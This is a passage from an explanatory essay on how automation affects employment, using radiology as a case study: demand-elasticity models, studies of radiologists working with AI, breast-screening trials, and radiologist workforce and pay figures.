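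*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) includes a formula showing how abruptly machines could become able to do an entire job. If machines can do a fraction β of all tasks, and a job's τ core tasks are scattered at random among all tasks, the chance that machines can do the entire job is β^τ. For a job with 20 core tasks, that chance rises from 12 percent when β is 0.9 to 82 percent when β is 0.99. Real tasks are less random. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that AI tends to take over runs of adjacent steps, so a job's core tasks may well become automatable together, and sooner than the formula implies.

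### Expert and simple tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) reports that after 1980 computers took over much of the routine work of two kinds of American clerk, and that employment fell in one occupation and rose in the other.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Mostly simple, such as basic bookkeeping | Mostly expert, such as checking prices against a set minimum |
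| Work that remained | Solving problems, making decisions | Counting, stocking, weighing |
| Number in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Number in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines do not. If automation removes the simple tasks, people who could do only those no longer qualify, so employment falls and the remaining specialists earn more. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls. Both predictions are relative to the average occupation. Whether a task counts as expert depends on the occupation, since the same task may be the hardest part of one job and one of the simpler parts of another.

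To test this, they compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They used the vocabulary of these descriptions to rate how much expertise each task required, on the theory that specialised work calls for words that are rare in general English and belong to a recognisable field. Across 303 occupations, pay and employment moved in opposite directions, as they had predicted. Apart from these changes in expertise, employment tended to fall in occupations that lost tasks and rise in those that gained them. Losing tasks reduces demand for an occupation's labour, whereas a change in expertise alters the supply of people who can do the job.

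Bessen's explanation also fits the accounting clerks, because businesses may need only a limited amount of bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, but their model excludes it by assuming an elasticity above 1. The rise in the clerks' average pay could also fit limited demand, since an average rises when the lowest-paid people leave first. But satisfied demand would not explain why occupations that lost their expert tasks grew while their pay fell, so expertise probably matters as well as demand. Growing demand for radiologists' work would explain why they have gained in both numbers and pay, which neither pattern would explain by itself.

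Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that firms can keep a senior job while eliminating the less expert job beside it, whose holder used to do the task now automated. Freund and Mann argue in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* that people within one occupation can also fare differently, because the remaining tasks become more important and some workers are better at them than others.

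### How long demand can make up for automation

Suppose that 100 people provide a service that sells for $100. Half the price pays for their labour and half for everything else. Software takes over a share s of their working time at no cost, wages stay the same, and firms pass the whole saving on to customers. Compared with their old levels,

labour per unit = 1 − s

price = 1 − s/2

sales = (1 − s/2)^(−e)

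employment = (1 − s) × (1 − s/2)^(−e)

If s is 0.36, the labour in each unit costs $32 instead of $50, and the price falls to $82. Each unit needs 36 percent less work, so sales have to grow by 56 percent to keep all 100 people employed. An 18 percent price cut raises sales that much only if e is at least about 2.25. Bessen's threshold was 1 because labour was the only cost. Here labour is initially half the cost, so the first 1 percent saving on labour lowers the price by half a percent. The threshold therefore starts at about 2 for a small step, and it rises as automation proceeds.

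| Share of time automated | Workers if e = 1 | e = 2 | e = 3 | e = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 95 | 100 | 105 | 116 |
| 36% | 78 | 95 | 116 | 173 |
| 50% | 67 | 89 | 119 | 211 |
| 75% | 40 | 64 | 102 | 262 |
| 90% | 18 | 33 | 60 | 199 |
| 99% | 2 | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the elasticity of demand is 3, employment is 16 percent above its original level when software does 36 percent of the work. Employment peaks at about 18.5 percent above that level when software does half the work, falls below its original level when software does about 76 percent, and is 40 percent lower than it was originally when software does 90 percent. With more elastic demand, employment peaks at a higher level of automation but then falls more steeply. The peak comes at s = (e − 2) ÷ (e − 1), where s is the share of work done by software and e is the elasticity.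 For Amodei's remark to be literally true, with everyone still employed when software does 90 percent of the work, e would have to be about 3.85.

Automation and employment rise together in this occupation up to 36 percent, so until that point the machines are no threat to its workers. But the rise doesn't show how far automation will go, and if it goes far enough, employment falls to zero in every column. The growth in the number of radiologists is therefore evidence about the stage that automation has reached in radiology and about the demand for scans, but it cannot show that employment will hold up at a later stage.

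*AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023) has a similar model, in which AI first helps the people in an occupation and then, once it is capable enough, takes business from them. The study found that translators on an online freelancing platform lost business after the release of ChatGPT, while web developers gained it. It concludes that AI had passed the turning point in translation but not in web development, where clients still needed a person to complete a project. This is suggestive, but the study inferred where the turning point was from the same results that the turning point was meant to explain.

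Employment falls to zero at the end of each column because machines then do all of the occupation's work, whatever the other assumptions. In the example, it peaks before that because costs other than labour keep the price from falling below $50. If labour were the only cost and e stayed at 3, employment would keep rising until the last task, and at 90 percent automation it would be a hundred times its original level. Employment can also stop rising if demand becomes satisfied as the price falls, and this can bring the peak forward. If elasticity fell from 3 to 1 once the price reached $82, the occupation would employ 99 people at 50 percent automation instead of 119.

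The early growth is just as sensitive. If firms pass on only half of the saving, the price at 36 percent automation falls to $91 and employment drops to 85 instead of rising to 116. The result is the same if they pass on the full saving but the software costs half as much as the labour it replaces. Jevons also warned, in a passage that *Quotes, data and comments* reproduces, that a more efficient engine costs more to buy and maintain. If the remaining work needs scarcer skills and pay rises by 20 percent, employment at 36 percent automation is 93. Better quality can raise employment, because customers may buy more of a better service even at the old price.

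Finally, the formula assumes that when software can do some of a job's tasks, it frees the time spent on them, which isn't true of every job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs by how hard it is to separate their tasks. The Atlantic's *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* illustrates the difference with a recruiter, who can leave the sorting of résumés to AI and still interview candidates well, and a trial lawyer, who has to know the case thoroughly to answer a judge or cross-examine a witness. AI could read the case files, but the lawyer would have to read most of them anyway. An exposure score might put s above one half for the lawyer's job, even though AI frees almost none of the lawyer's time.

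## What AI does to the reading of medical images

A radiologist who signs a report is in much the same position as the trial lawyer. The radiologist still has to look at the scan even if software has already found the shadow on the lung, so the software can do the task without freeing the radiologist's time. The share of working time that AI frees, s, has so far been small in radiology, even where the software is very accurate.

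AI systems now detect abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and sometimes suggest a diagnosis (Wu, 2026, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*). Most answer one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest CT shows lung nodules. Mousa reported in Works in Progress that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer accounted for about 60 percent of the models on sale in 2025, but for only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. About 30 percent of American radiologists used AI routinely that year, according to Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school. One of them, Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan, is optimistic about the technology but told the site that it currently adds to the work: "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI."

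### Accuracy on a benchmark and in a clinic

Two numbers describe how accurate a test is. Sensitivity is the percentage of people with a disease who test positive. Specificity is the percentage of people without the disease who test negative.

Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and 80 of them have cancer. A radiologist with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98.5 percent finds 64 of the cancers and calls back 149 healthy women for further tests. The radiologist would find about one more cancer if sensitivity were one percentage point higher, but would call back 99 more healthy women if specificity were one point lower. When a disease is rare, a small loss of specificity therefore creates a lot of work.

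Most software gives each image a score and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms, so a tool can seem more sensitive than a doctor just because it flags more images. Researchers avoid this problem by using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

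Researchers compare software with doctors on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images with agreed answers. The images tend to be sharp and the diagnoses clear, because the people who assemble the sets leave out blurred pictures and disputed cases. Hospitals also use different scanners and record data differently. Mousa reports that a tool's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a hospital that did not supply its training data. Of the 2024 models whose makers stated the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they make bright streaks in the image.

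Doctors also perform differently in tests than in practice. One study of 27 doctors who read mammograms found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a standard test set and on real patients. A benchmark score for software therefore doesn't show how doctors will use its advice, and the first commercial tools failed largely because of how doctors used it.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was software from the 1990s that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. In trials, radiologists who used it were more accurate than those who worked alone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, approved it in 1998. In 2001 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began to pay radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of the country's mammograms.

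CAD performed poorly in ordinary clinics. Researchers analysed 430,000 screening mammograms taken from 200,000 women at 43 community clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted CAD, doctors carried out 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancers than before. In a review of ten trials of CAD and seventeen studies of double reading, in which two people read every image, CAD led doctors to call back 10 percent more women without finding more cancers, while a second human reader found more cancers and slightly reduced the number of women called back.

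Later versions of the software did little better. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, and found no difference in sensitivity or specificity, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*. Radiologists did find more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts, with CAD. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018, twenty years after the approval. By then most American radiologists had used CAD for a decade, and it had not replaced any of their reading.

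### How radiologists use a second opinion from a machine

CAD might have failed because its software was weak. In 2017 a model called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and many deep-learning tools with similar benchmark results followed. Researchers could then test whether a doctor with a good tool does better than a doctor alone.

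*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the image alone, the image with the patient's clinical history, the image with the AI's predictions, or all three. One group read every case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case so that they would forget it. Most of the diseases have no definitive test, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

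The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their own estimates moved 18 percent closer to them. Their accuracy did not improve on average, because the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent but less accurate when it was uncertain. They also took 4 percent longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

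To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who weighs evidence perfectly. In simplified form, their model is

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

The odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the disease is present than when it is absent. A perfect reasoner would set the weights b and d to 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that the radiologist did not already know. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own view. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own view, although both were based on the same X-ray.

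A radiologist might put the chance of pneumonia at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and then see an AI prediction that is four times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if not. If the prediction reflects evidence the radiologist has not considered, the estimate should rise to even odds, or 50 percent. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist answers about 30 percent, which is too low. But if the prediction reflects only a shadow the radiologist has already taken into account, the estimate should stay at 20 percent, and 30 percent is too high. Radiologists can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still count some of its evidence twice.

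Double counting would explain why uncertain predictions did harm. When the AI estimated the chance of disease at between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, whereas a perfect reasoner with the same information would have lowered them.

A perfect combination of the radiologists' and the AI's assessments would have had an AUC of 0.88, only slightly better than the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best way to divide the cases, given how radiologists actually behave and what their time costs. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. This counts against the view that AI will mainly help radiologists with work they go on doing. If using the two together brings no gain, a hospital that wants to benefit from accurate software has a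 reason to assign whole cases to it instead of to radiologists.

Some radiologists did benefit, however. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same 227 radiologists with a simpler measure, whether each yes-or-no judgement on 15 kinds of finding agreed with the specialists. Accuracy was 90.09 percent without AI and 90.61 percent with it. The gain was larger for radiologists who were less accurate on their own, and for those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. These effects were also small. A typical difference between radiologists in either trait was associated with a difference in gain of half to two-thirds of a percentage point. Training people to judge their own reliability might help a little, but Martin measured associations and did not test any training.

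The experiment used past cases, and the radiologists had seen only fifty examples of the AI's output before they started. People who work with a tool for years might learn when to trust it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The system introduced an FDA-cleared AI tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12 percent in the second, and the rate then stayed roughly level. When the AI found no clot, they agreed with it about 97 percent of the time throughout.

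The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. The researchers could not tell which, because they could see when a radiologist and the AI disagreed but not which was correct. Radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10 percent of scans both before and after they began using the AI, so it did not lead them to find noticeably more. Even after five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

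Doctors can trust the software too much, a danger known as automation bias. In a 2004 study that Mousa describes, breast-screening specialists who read mammograms with CAD prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts found 68 percent. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, apparently because doctors took the absence of a mark to mean the film was clear. Wu worries most about trainees, who have not yet seen enough scans to notice when the machine is wrong, and suggests they interpret each image before seeing the AI's assessment. This protects their skills but gives up any time the AI might have saved.

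Readers trusted AI too little in the experiment and too much in the 2004 study. These results are compatible because readers are more likely to question a prediction with a stated probability than the absence of a mark. In both studies, readers working with AI did worse than the quality of the AI would suggest.

### Reading time and the number of readers

The number of radiologists a hospital needs depends on how long they spend on each scan, and the evidence conflicts on whether AI shortens that time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27 percent. They also cite a study of a hospital that introduced an AI tool for lung clots, which found no change nine months later in how quickly emergency patients got their results. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI made reading slightly slower.

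Their own study is often read as evidence of a large gain in productivity. After the hospitals started using the AI, the number of scans was 16 percent higher, and the average radiologist read 10.4 of these scans a month, up from 5.3. If both figures described the same change, the hospitals would have needed about 40 percent fewer readers, since 1.16 ÷ 1.96 is 0.59. The number of radiologists who signed reports fell from 309 to 187, which seems to confirm this.

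The 16 percent increase, however, compares 54,150 scans over about 7.4 years before the AI with 62,915 scans over at most 5.2 years after it. Per year, the volume rose by about 65 percent. The total numbers of radiologists are not directly comparable either, because more people come and go in a longer period. The months in which the average radiologist read such scans added up to 1.7 years in both periods, so roughly 71 radiologists read them in a typical month before the AI and 61 after it.

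| | Before the AI | After the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans in the whole period | 54,150 | 62,915 | +16% |
| Length of the period, in years | 7.4 | up to 5.2 | |
| Scans per year | about 7,300 | about 12,100 | +65% |
| Radiologists who signed at least one report | 309 | 187 | −39% |
| Radiologists reading in a typical month | about 71 | about 61 | −14% |
| Scans per radiologist per month | 5.3 | 10.4 | +96% |

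Even the 14 percent is probably too high, because some sites got the AI up to three years later than others. Allowing for this would raise the estimated growth in scans and shrink the estimated fall in readers. Most likely, demand for these scans grew quickly, and about as many radiologists as before, or somewhat fewer, read them.

It is doubtful that AI made this possible. The study is descriptive and has no comparison group of hospitals without the tool, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues name staffing and the general growth in scans as other possible explanations. For the typical radiologist, more than 99 percent of the AI's alerts arrived when the scan was already open, so the AI rarely helped decide which scan to read first. Ten scans a month is also a small part of a radiologist's work. The increase from five to ten may only mean that a hospital has assigned this kind of scan to fewer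 radiologists, such as those who cover the emergency department, which ordered 56 percent of the scans before the AI and 75 percent after it.

The paper's measure of speed doesn't show whether AI made reading faster either. The average time per scan stayed close to 3.6 hours, but this runs from the doctor's order to the diagnosis and is largely waiting, so it would hardly change if reading took two minutes less. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged. The share of patients who died within a year was stable at just under 12 percent, but the share who died within 30 days rose from 4.3 to 5.1 percent. More emergency patients and the pandemic could easily explain that rise, and the study gives no reason to blame the AI. But because these factors also affected mortality, the study gives little support to the claim that AI raised output safely.

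### Replacing the second reader

The best evidence that AI can save radiologists' labour comes from breast screening in Europe, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas to help them.

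*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results after two years.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
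| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers at screening. This is a clear case of task displacement, since AI took over the second reading of most mammograms without lowering the quality of screening.

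The trial's main question was whether screening with AI would miss more cancers that were then found between screenings. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent in these interval cancers. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The AI therefore narrowly met the criterion, but the trial did not establish that it prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result by presenting the 12 percent reduction as proven.

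The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were found in the next two years. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra cancers found at screening would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Finding them early raises the measured sensitivity whether it saves lives or leads to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm.

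Evidence from outside the trial is consistent with its results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that AI reduced reading in Denmark's national programme by 33.5 percent while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about as many women with AI as without. Neither the Danish nor the German results came from a randomised trial, so other changes could explain part of the improvement.

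The saving in labour depends on having two readers. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a clinic that copied the Swedish method would increase its readings per woman from 1 to 1.15. It could expect better detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a Korean study of AI with single reading in which detection rose by 13.8 percent with no significant change in the number of women called back. A radiologist still read every image in that study. Where one reader is the norm, AI would save readings only if it cleared some mammograms without a radiologist.

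AI may already be accurate enough to read some screening mammograms without a radiologist. The same review describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists did, close enough to count as non-inferior. One radiologist with AI found 104 percent as many. However, ecancer quotes Gommers as saying that the MASAI results do not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial.

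How a clinic uses AI matters as much as how accurate the AI is. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports on a programme that used AI as an additional reader to catch cancers that people had missed. The additional reader found more cancers but increased the workload by 6 percent. The researchers calculated that using the same AI to decide which mammograms need a second human reader would have cut the workload by up to 44 percent.

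Cutting readings by 44 percent also cuts radiologists' total work by much less than 44 percent. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway and reading times from 15 of them. The researchers allowed one minute per reading, although half of the recorded readings took 25 seconds or less. On that basis, reading the country's 247,000 screening mammograms twice took 6.5 of the 70.7 radiologist positions in 2024, or 9 percent. Replacing one of the two readers with AI everywhere would save half of that, or 4.5 percent of breast radiologists' total work. They spend most of their time on other tasks, such as examining women who were called back, discussing doubtful cases and diagnosing patients with symptoms.

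Even this saving could disappear if the AI led radiologists to call back more women, because each callback takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. Norway calls back 3.2 percent of the women it screens. On the Norwegian figures, an increase to about 4.8 percent would cancel the time saved on reading. MASAI suggests that this is unlikely. At one minute per reading and one hour per callback, the Swedish radiologists saved about 807 hours on reading and spent about 83 hours on the additional callbacks. Screening 53,000 women with AI therefore saved about 725 hours overall, a little over half a year's work for one radiologist.

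In the formula for employment, s for Norway's breast radiologists would be 0.045. With s that small, employment hardly changes whatever the elasticity of demand, so the number of radiologists in such a service is almost no evidence of what would happen if AI did most of their work.

### Models that draft the whole report

Until recently, a hospital that wanted AI to cover a radiologist's ordinary work would have needed dozens of separate tools, each built to detect one finding. Mousa listed this need for separate tools in 2025 among the main limits of AI in radiology. Newer models analyze the whole image and draft a report, which a radiologist corrects and signs.

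The FDA gave two of these models a "breakthrough device" designation in 2026. The first, in March, was a chest X-ray model from Cognita, a company founded by Stanford researchers and now owned by a large radiology practice. The second, in June, was First Read, from the radiology software company Aidoc, which was designated for detecting and describing four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, explains that the designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and a faster review. The designation, which nearly 1,300 products have received, does not give permission to sell. As of June, the FDA had not authorised any model of this kind, but radiologists were already using several in approved research studies.

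With these models, the technology no longer requires a separate tool for each finding. They could also cover rare conditions for which nobody has built a tool. But wider coverage makes false findings harder to avoid. If a model checks an X-ray for 1,000 findings with a specificity of 99.9 percent on each, the draft report for a healthy patient will contain one false finding on average. Louis Blankemeier, the head of Cognita, told Palmer that it would be infeasible to test every finding separately, as makers of the older tools do.

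Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford who has evaluated more than ten of these models, finds them generally weak at measuring abnormalities and locating them precisely, and some still describe things that are not in the image. These findings are a partial answer to Narayanan, who could find no task at which radiologists still beat AI. Hong also reports that the models differ a good deal depending on where their training images came from, so moving a tool from one hospital to another is probably still a problem. Automation bias could also get worse, because a fluent draft leaves the radiologist less to do than a mark on an image does.

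There is still little published evidence on how AI affects reading time. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) cites a preliminary figure from Cognita's parent company, which reports from its own data that its model made reading chest X-rays 18 percent more efficient. If that means 18 percent more X-rays per hour, each one takes about 15 percent less time. That would be useful, but it would save much less time than removing a reader altogether.

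Blankemeier expects radiologists to move from dictating reports to checking and editing AI drafts. Drafts save dictation time, but a radiologist who checks one properly still has to examine the image. Elad Walach, the head of Aidoc, told Palmer that a tool brings no benefit if it drafts only the simple cases or if radiologists do not trust it. The large savings would come when radiologists can safely sign a draft without studying the image, and a hospital might then reasonably question whether it still needs a radiologist to sign.

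## Why radiologists are still in demand, and whether other jobs are alike

For now, American hospitals want more radiologists than they can find. Whether this should reassure other workers depends on the reason, since some possible reasons apply to many jobs and others to hardly any. Radiologists may still be in demand because reading scans is only part of their work, because doctors keep ordering more scans, because the rules require a physician, or because the country trains too few radiologists.

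### Headcount, training places and vacancies

Nobody knows exactly how many radiologists work in the United States. A team at Yale counted 38,306 in 2022, 12 percent more than in 2010, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The population also grew, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, by Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, counted 37,482 in Medicare's files for 2023.

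Official employment statistics give much lower numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* lists 28,700 jobs for radiologists in 2025, while an earlier Bureau table lists 31,960 for May 2023. The two figures come from different statistical programmes, and the 2023 estimate has a standard error of about 1,700, so they don't establish that employment fell by a tenth. The Bureau also puts 367,400 doctors, more than two-fifths of the total, in the category "all other", which may well include radiologists whose employers did not name a specialty.

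After medical school, future radiologists spend several years as residents, working under supervision in a hospital. Training programmes offered 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a record at the time, and 1,239 in 2026, according to the match results in AuntMinnie (2026). The Yale team's total for 2025 is higher, at 1,449, apparently because it also includes interventional radiology, in which doctors use images to guide procedures, and places for doctors with earlier training. By the team's count, the number of places has grown by a third since 2010.

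Vacancies are plentiful, but many fill quickly. RadBoard, a recruiting platform for radiologists, found 7,469 open positions in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. These long-standing vacancies equal about 4 percent of the profession, if it has 38,000 members. They cluster in certain states, and Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) called the shortage real but smaller and more local than people believed. In a RadBoard study of 20,800 advertisements, described on the blog of the software vendor RT Medical, at least 47 percent were repeats of the same vacancy, and employers filled about a quarter of the openings within a week. However, 67 percent of the radiologists in a survey covered by AuntMinnie's *ACR/RBMA workforce survey* said their practice had too few staff. That is compatible with RadBoard's count, since a practice can be short of people without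 advertising a post.

Forecasters do not expect the shortage of radiologists to end soon or the profession to grow rapidly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 29,600 jobs in 2035, an increase of 3 percent, which is the average for all occupations and slightly less than the 4 percent it projects for all physicians. A CNN article, reproduced in GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't* (2026), gave 5 percent and described radiology as growing faster than average. It probably used the bureau's 5 percent projection for the technologists who operate the scanners.

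Christensen and colleagues project 47,119 radiologists in 2055 if the number of training places stays the same, an increase of about 26 percent, and 52,591 if it keeps growing. Use of imaging would rise by 17 to 27 percent over the same period, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage*, so the shortage would stay about as large as it is now. The imaging projection assumes that people of a given age will have as many scans as they do today. It is useful for judging the effect of ageing, but it doesn't account for the possibility that AI will make reading scans much faster.

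### What radiologists earn

Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to the 2026 edition of an annual survey by Medscape, a medical news site. Some articles give the 2025 average as $520,000, but that figure comes from the previous edition, published in April 2025. Medscape later corrected it to $526,000, as Stempniak (2025) reported in *Medscape drops radiology to 3rd highest paid specialty after scrubbing salary survey*. The previous edition presumably covers 2024, since Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiologists now earn more than radiologists or plastic surgeons* explains that the 2026 edition covers what doctors earned in 2025.

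Doximity, a professional network for doctors, runs a separate survey. Its average for 2024 (Allegretto, 2025, in *Doximity*) is almost the same as Medscape's for 2025, which adds to the confusion.

| Survey | Earnings in 2024 | Earnings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medscape, average | $526,000 (first published as $520,000) | $571,000 |
| Doximity, average | $571,749 | $609,684 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, median | – | $420,860 |

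Medscape's averages come from few radiologists, about 220 in the earlier edition and 177 in the later one, according to Stempniak's *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. If individual pay typically differs from the average by $200,000, an average of 177 answers is uncertain by about $30,000 in either direction. Doximity collects far more responses across medicine. It also adjusts for location, experience and hours, according to Advisory Board (2026). Its 2022 survey covered only doctors who worked at least 40 hours a week, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists among top 10 highest paid medical specialists in 2022*. Leaving out part-time doctors raises the average.

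The official figure is lower partly because it is a median, so a few very high earners do not raise it. It may also include residents, since the lowest-paid tenth of radiologists in the 2023 data earned less than $79,760, about what a hospital pays a resident.

Despite these differences, both surveys show radiologists' pay rising faster than physicians' pay overall. Doximity's figures for 2025, reported in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*, show pay rising 6.6 percent for radiologists and 2 percent for all physicians. Medscape found increases of 9 percent for radiologists and 3 percent for all physicians.

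### The work besides reading

The most common explanation is that radiologists do much more than read images. In Works in Progress, Mousa cites a 2012 study that followed staff radiologists in three hospitals and found they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest overseeing examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking which scans their colleagues had ordered. Mousa concludes that if AI became better at reading images, radiologists might spend more time on these other tasks.

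The 36 percent describes hospital staff in 2012, and many radiologists now work differently. A reader of the article pointed out in a comment that some read images from home all day, with almost no contact with patients and little with other doctors. In the RadBoard job listing data reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, 49.3 percent of openings at groups owned by private equity firms did not require the radiologist to be on site, compared with 12.8 percent at hospital systems. If AI halved reading time, it would free 18 percent of the day for a hospital radiologist who spends 36 percent of it reading, and 45 percent for a remote radiologist who spends 90 percent of it reading. Hinton's 2016 forecast, which considered only image analysis, fits remote readers much better than it fits hospital staff.

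Even in hospitals, having other tasks does not guarantee anyone a job. If software did all the reading and the other work stayed the same, a hospital would need about a third fewer hours from its radiologists. They could spend the spare time talking longer with patients and colleagues, but only if the hospital thought this was worth a radiologist's salary. AI has so far freed so little reading time that the past decade provides little evidence on whether other tasks protect radiologists' jobs.

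### More scans

Radiology has already had one large rise in productivity. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, which radiologists could open immediately on a screen. Within a year of the change at Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists there were 27 percent more productive at reading plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive at reading CT scans. Mousa reports that nobody lost a job. In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, although doctor visits did not rise proportionally.

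Shorter waits help explain the increase. After the switch to digital imaging, the typical time to report an X-ray fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from the emergency department, and from 84 hours to 35 for those admitted to hospital. A scan is more useful when the doctor gets the result before choosing a treatment. Whole-body CT, which doctors had reserved for exceptional accident cases, became common once it was fast enough.

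The growth in scans was large enough to offset a 27 percent gain in productivity. Offsetting a 98 percent gain, which lets one radiologist do nearly the work of two, would have required CT to grow considerably faster than imaging as a whole, and the whole-body scans suggest that it did. But the comparison is loose, because it compares one Canadian hospital with the whole United States, and the scanners also became faster during those years.

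Demand for scans also responds to price less directly than demand for cotton did. Insured patients rarely pay the full cost, and Medicare sets its own fees, so faster reading does not automatically make scans cheaper. Doctors and patients benefit mainly from a shorter wait. Once reports come back within the hour, reading them even faster may lead to few additional scans.

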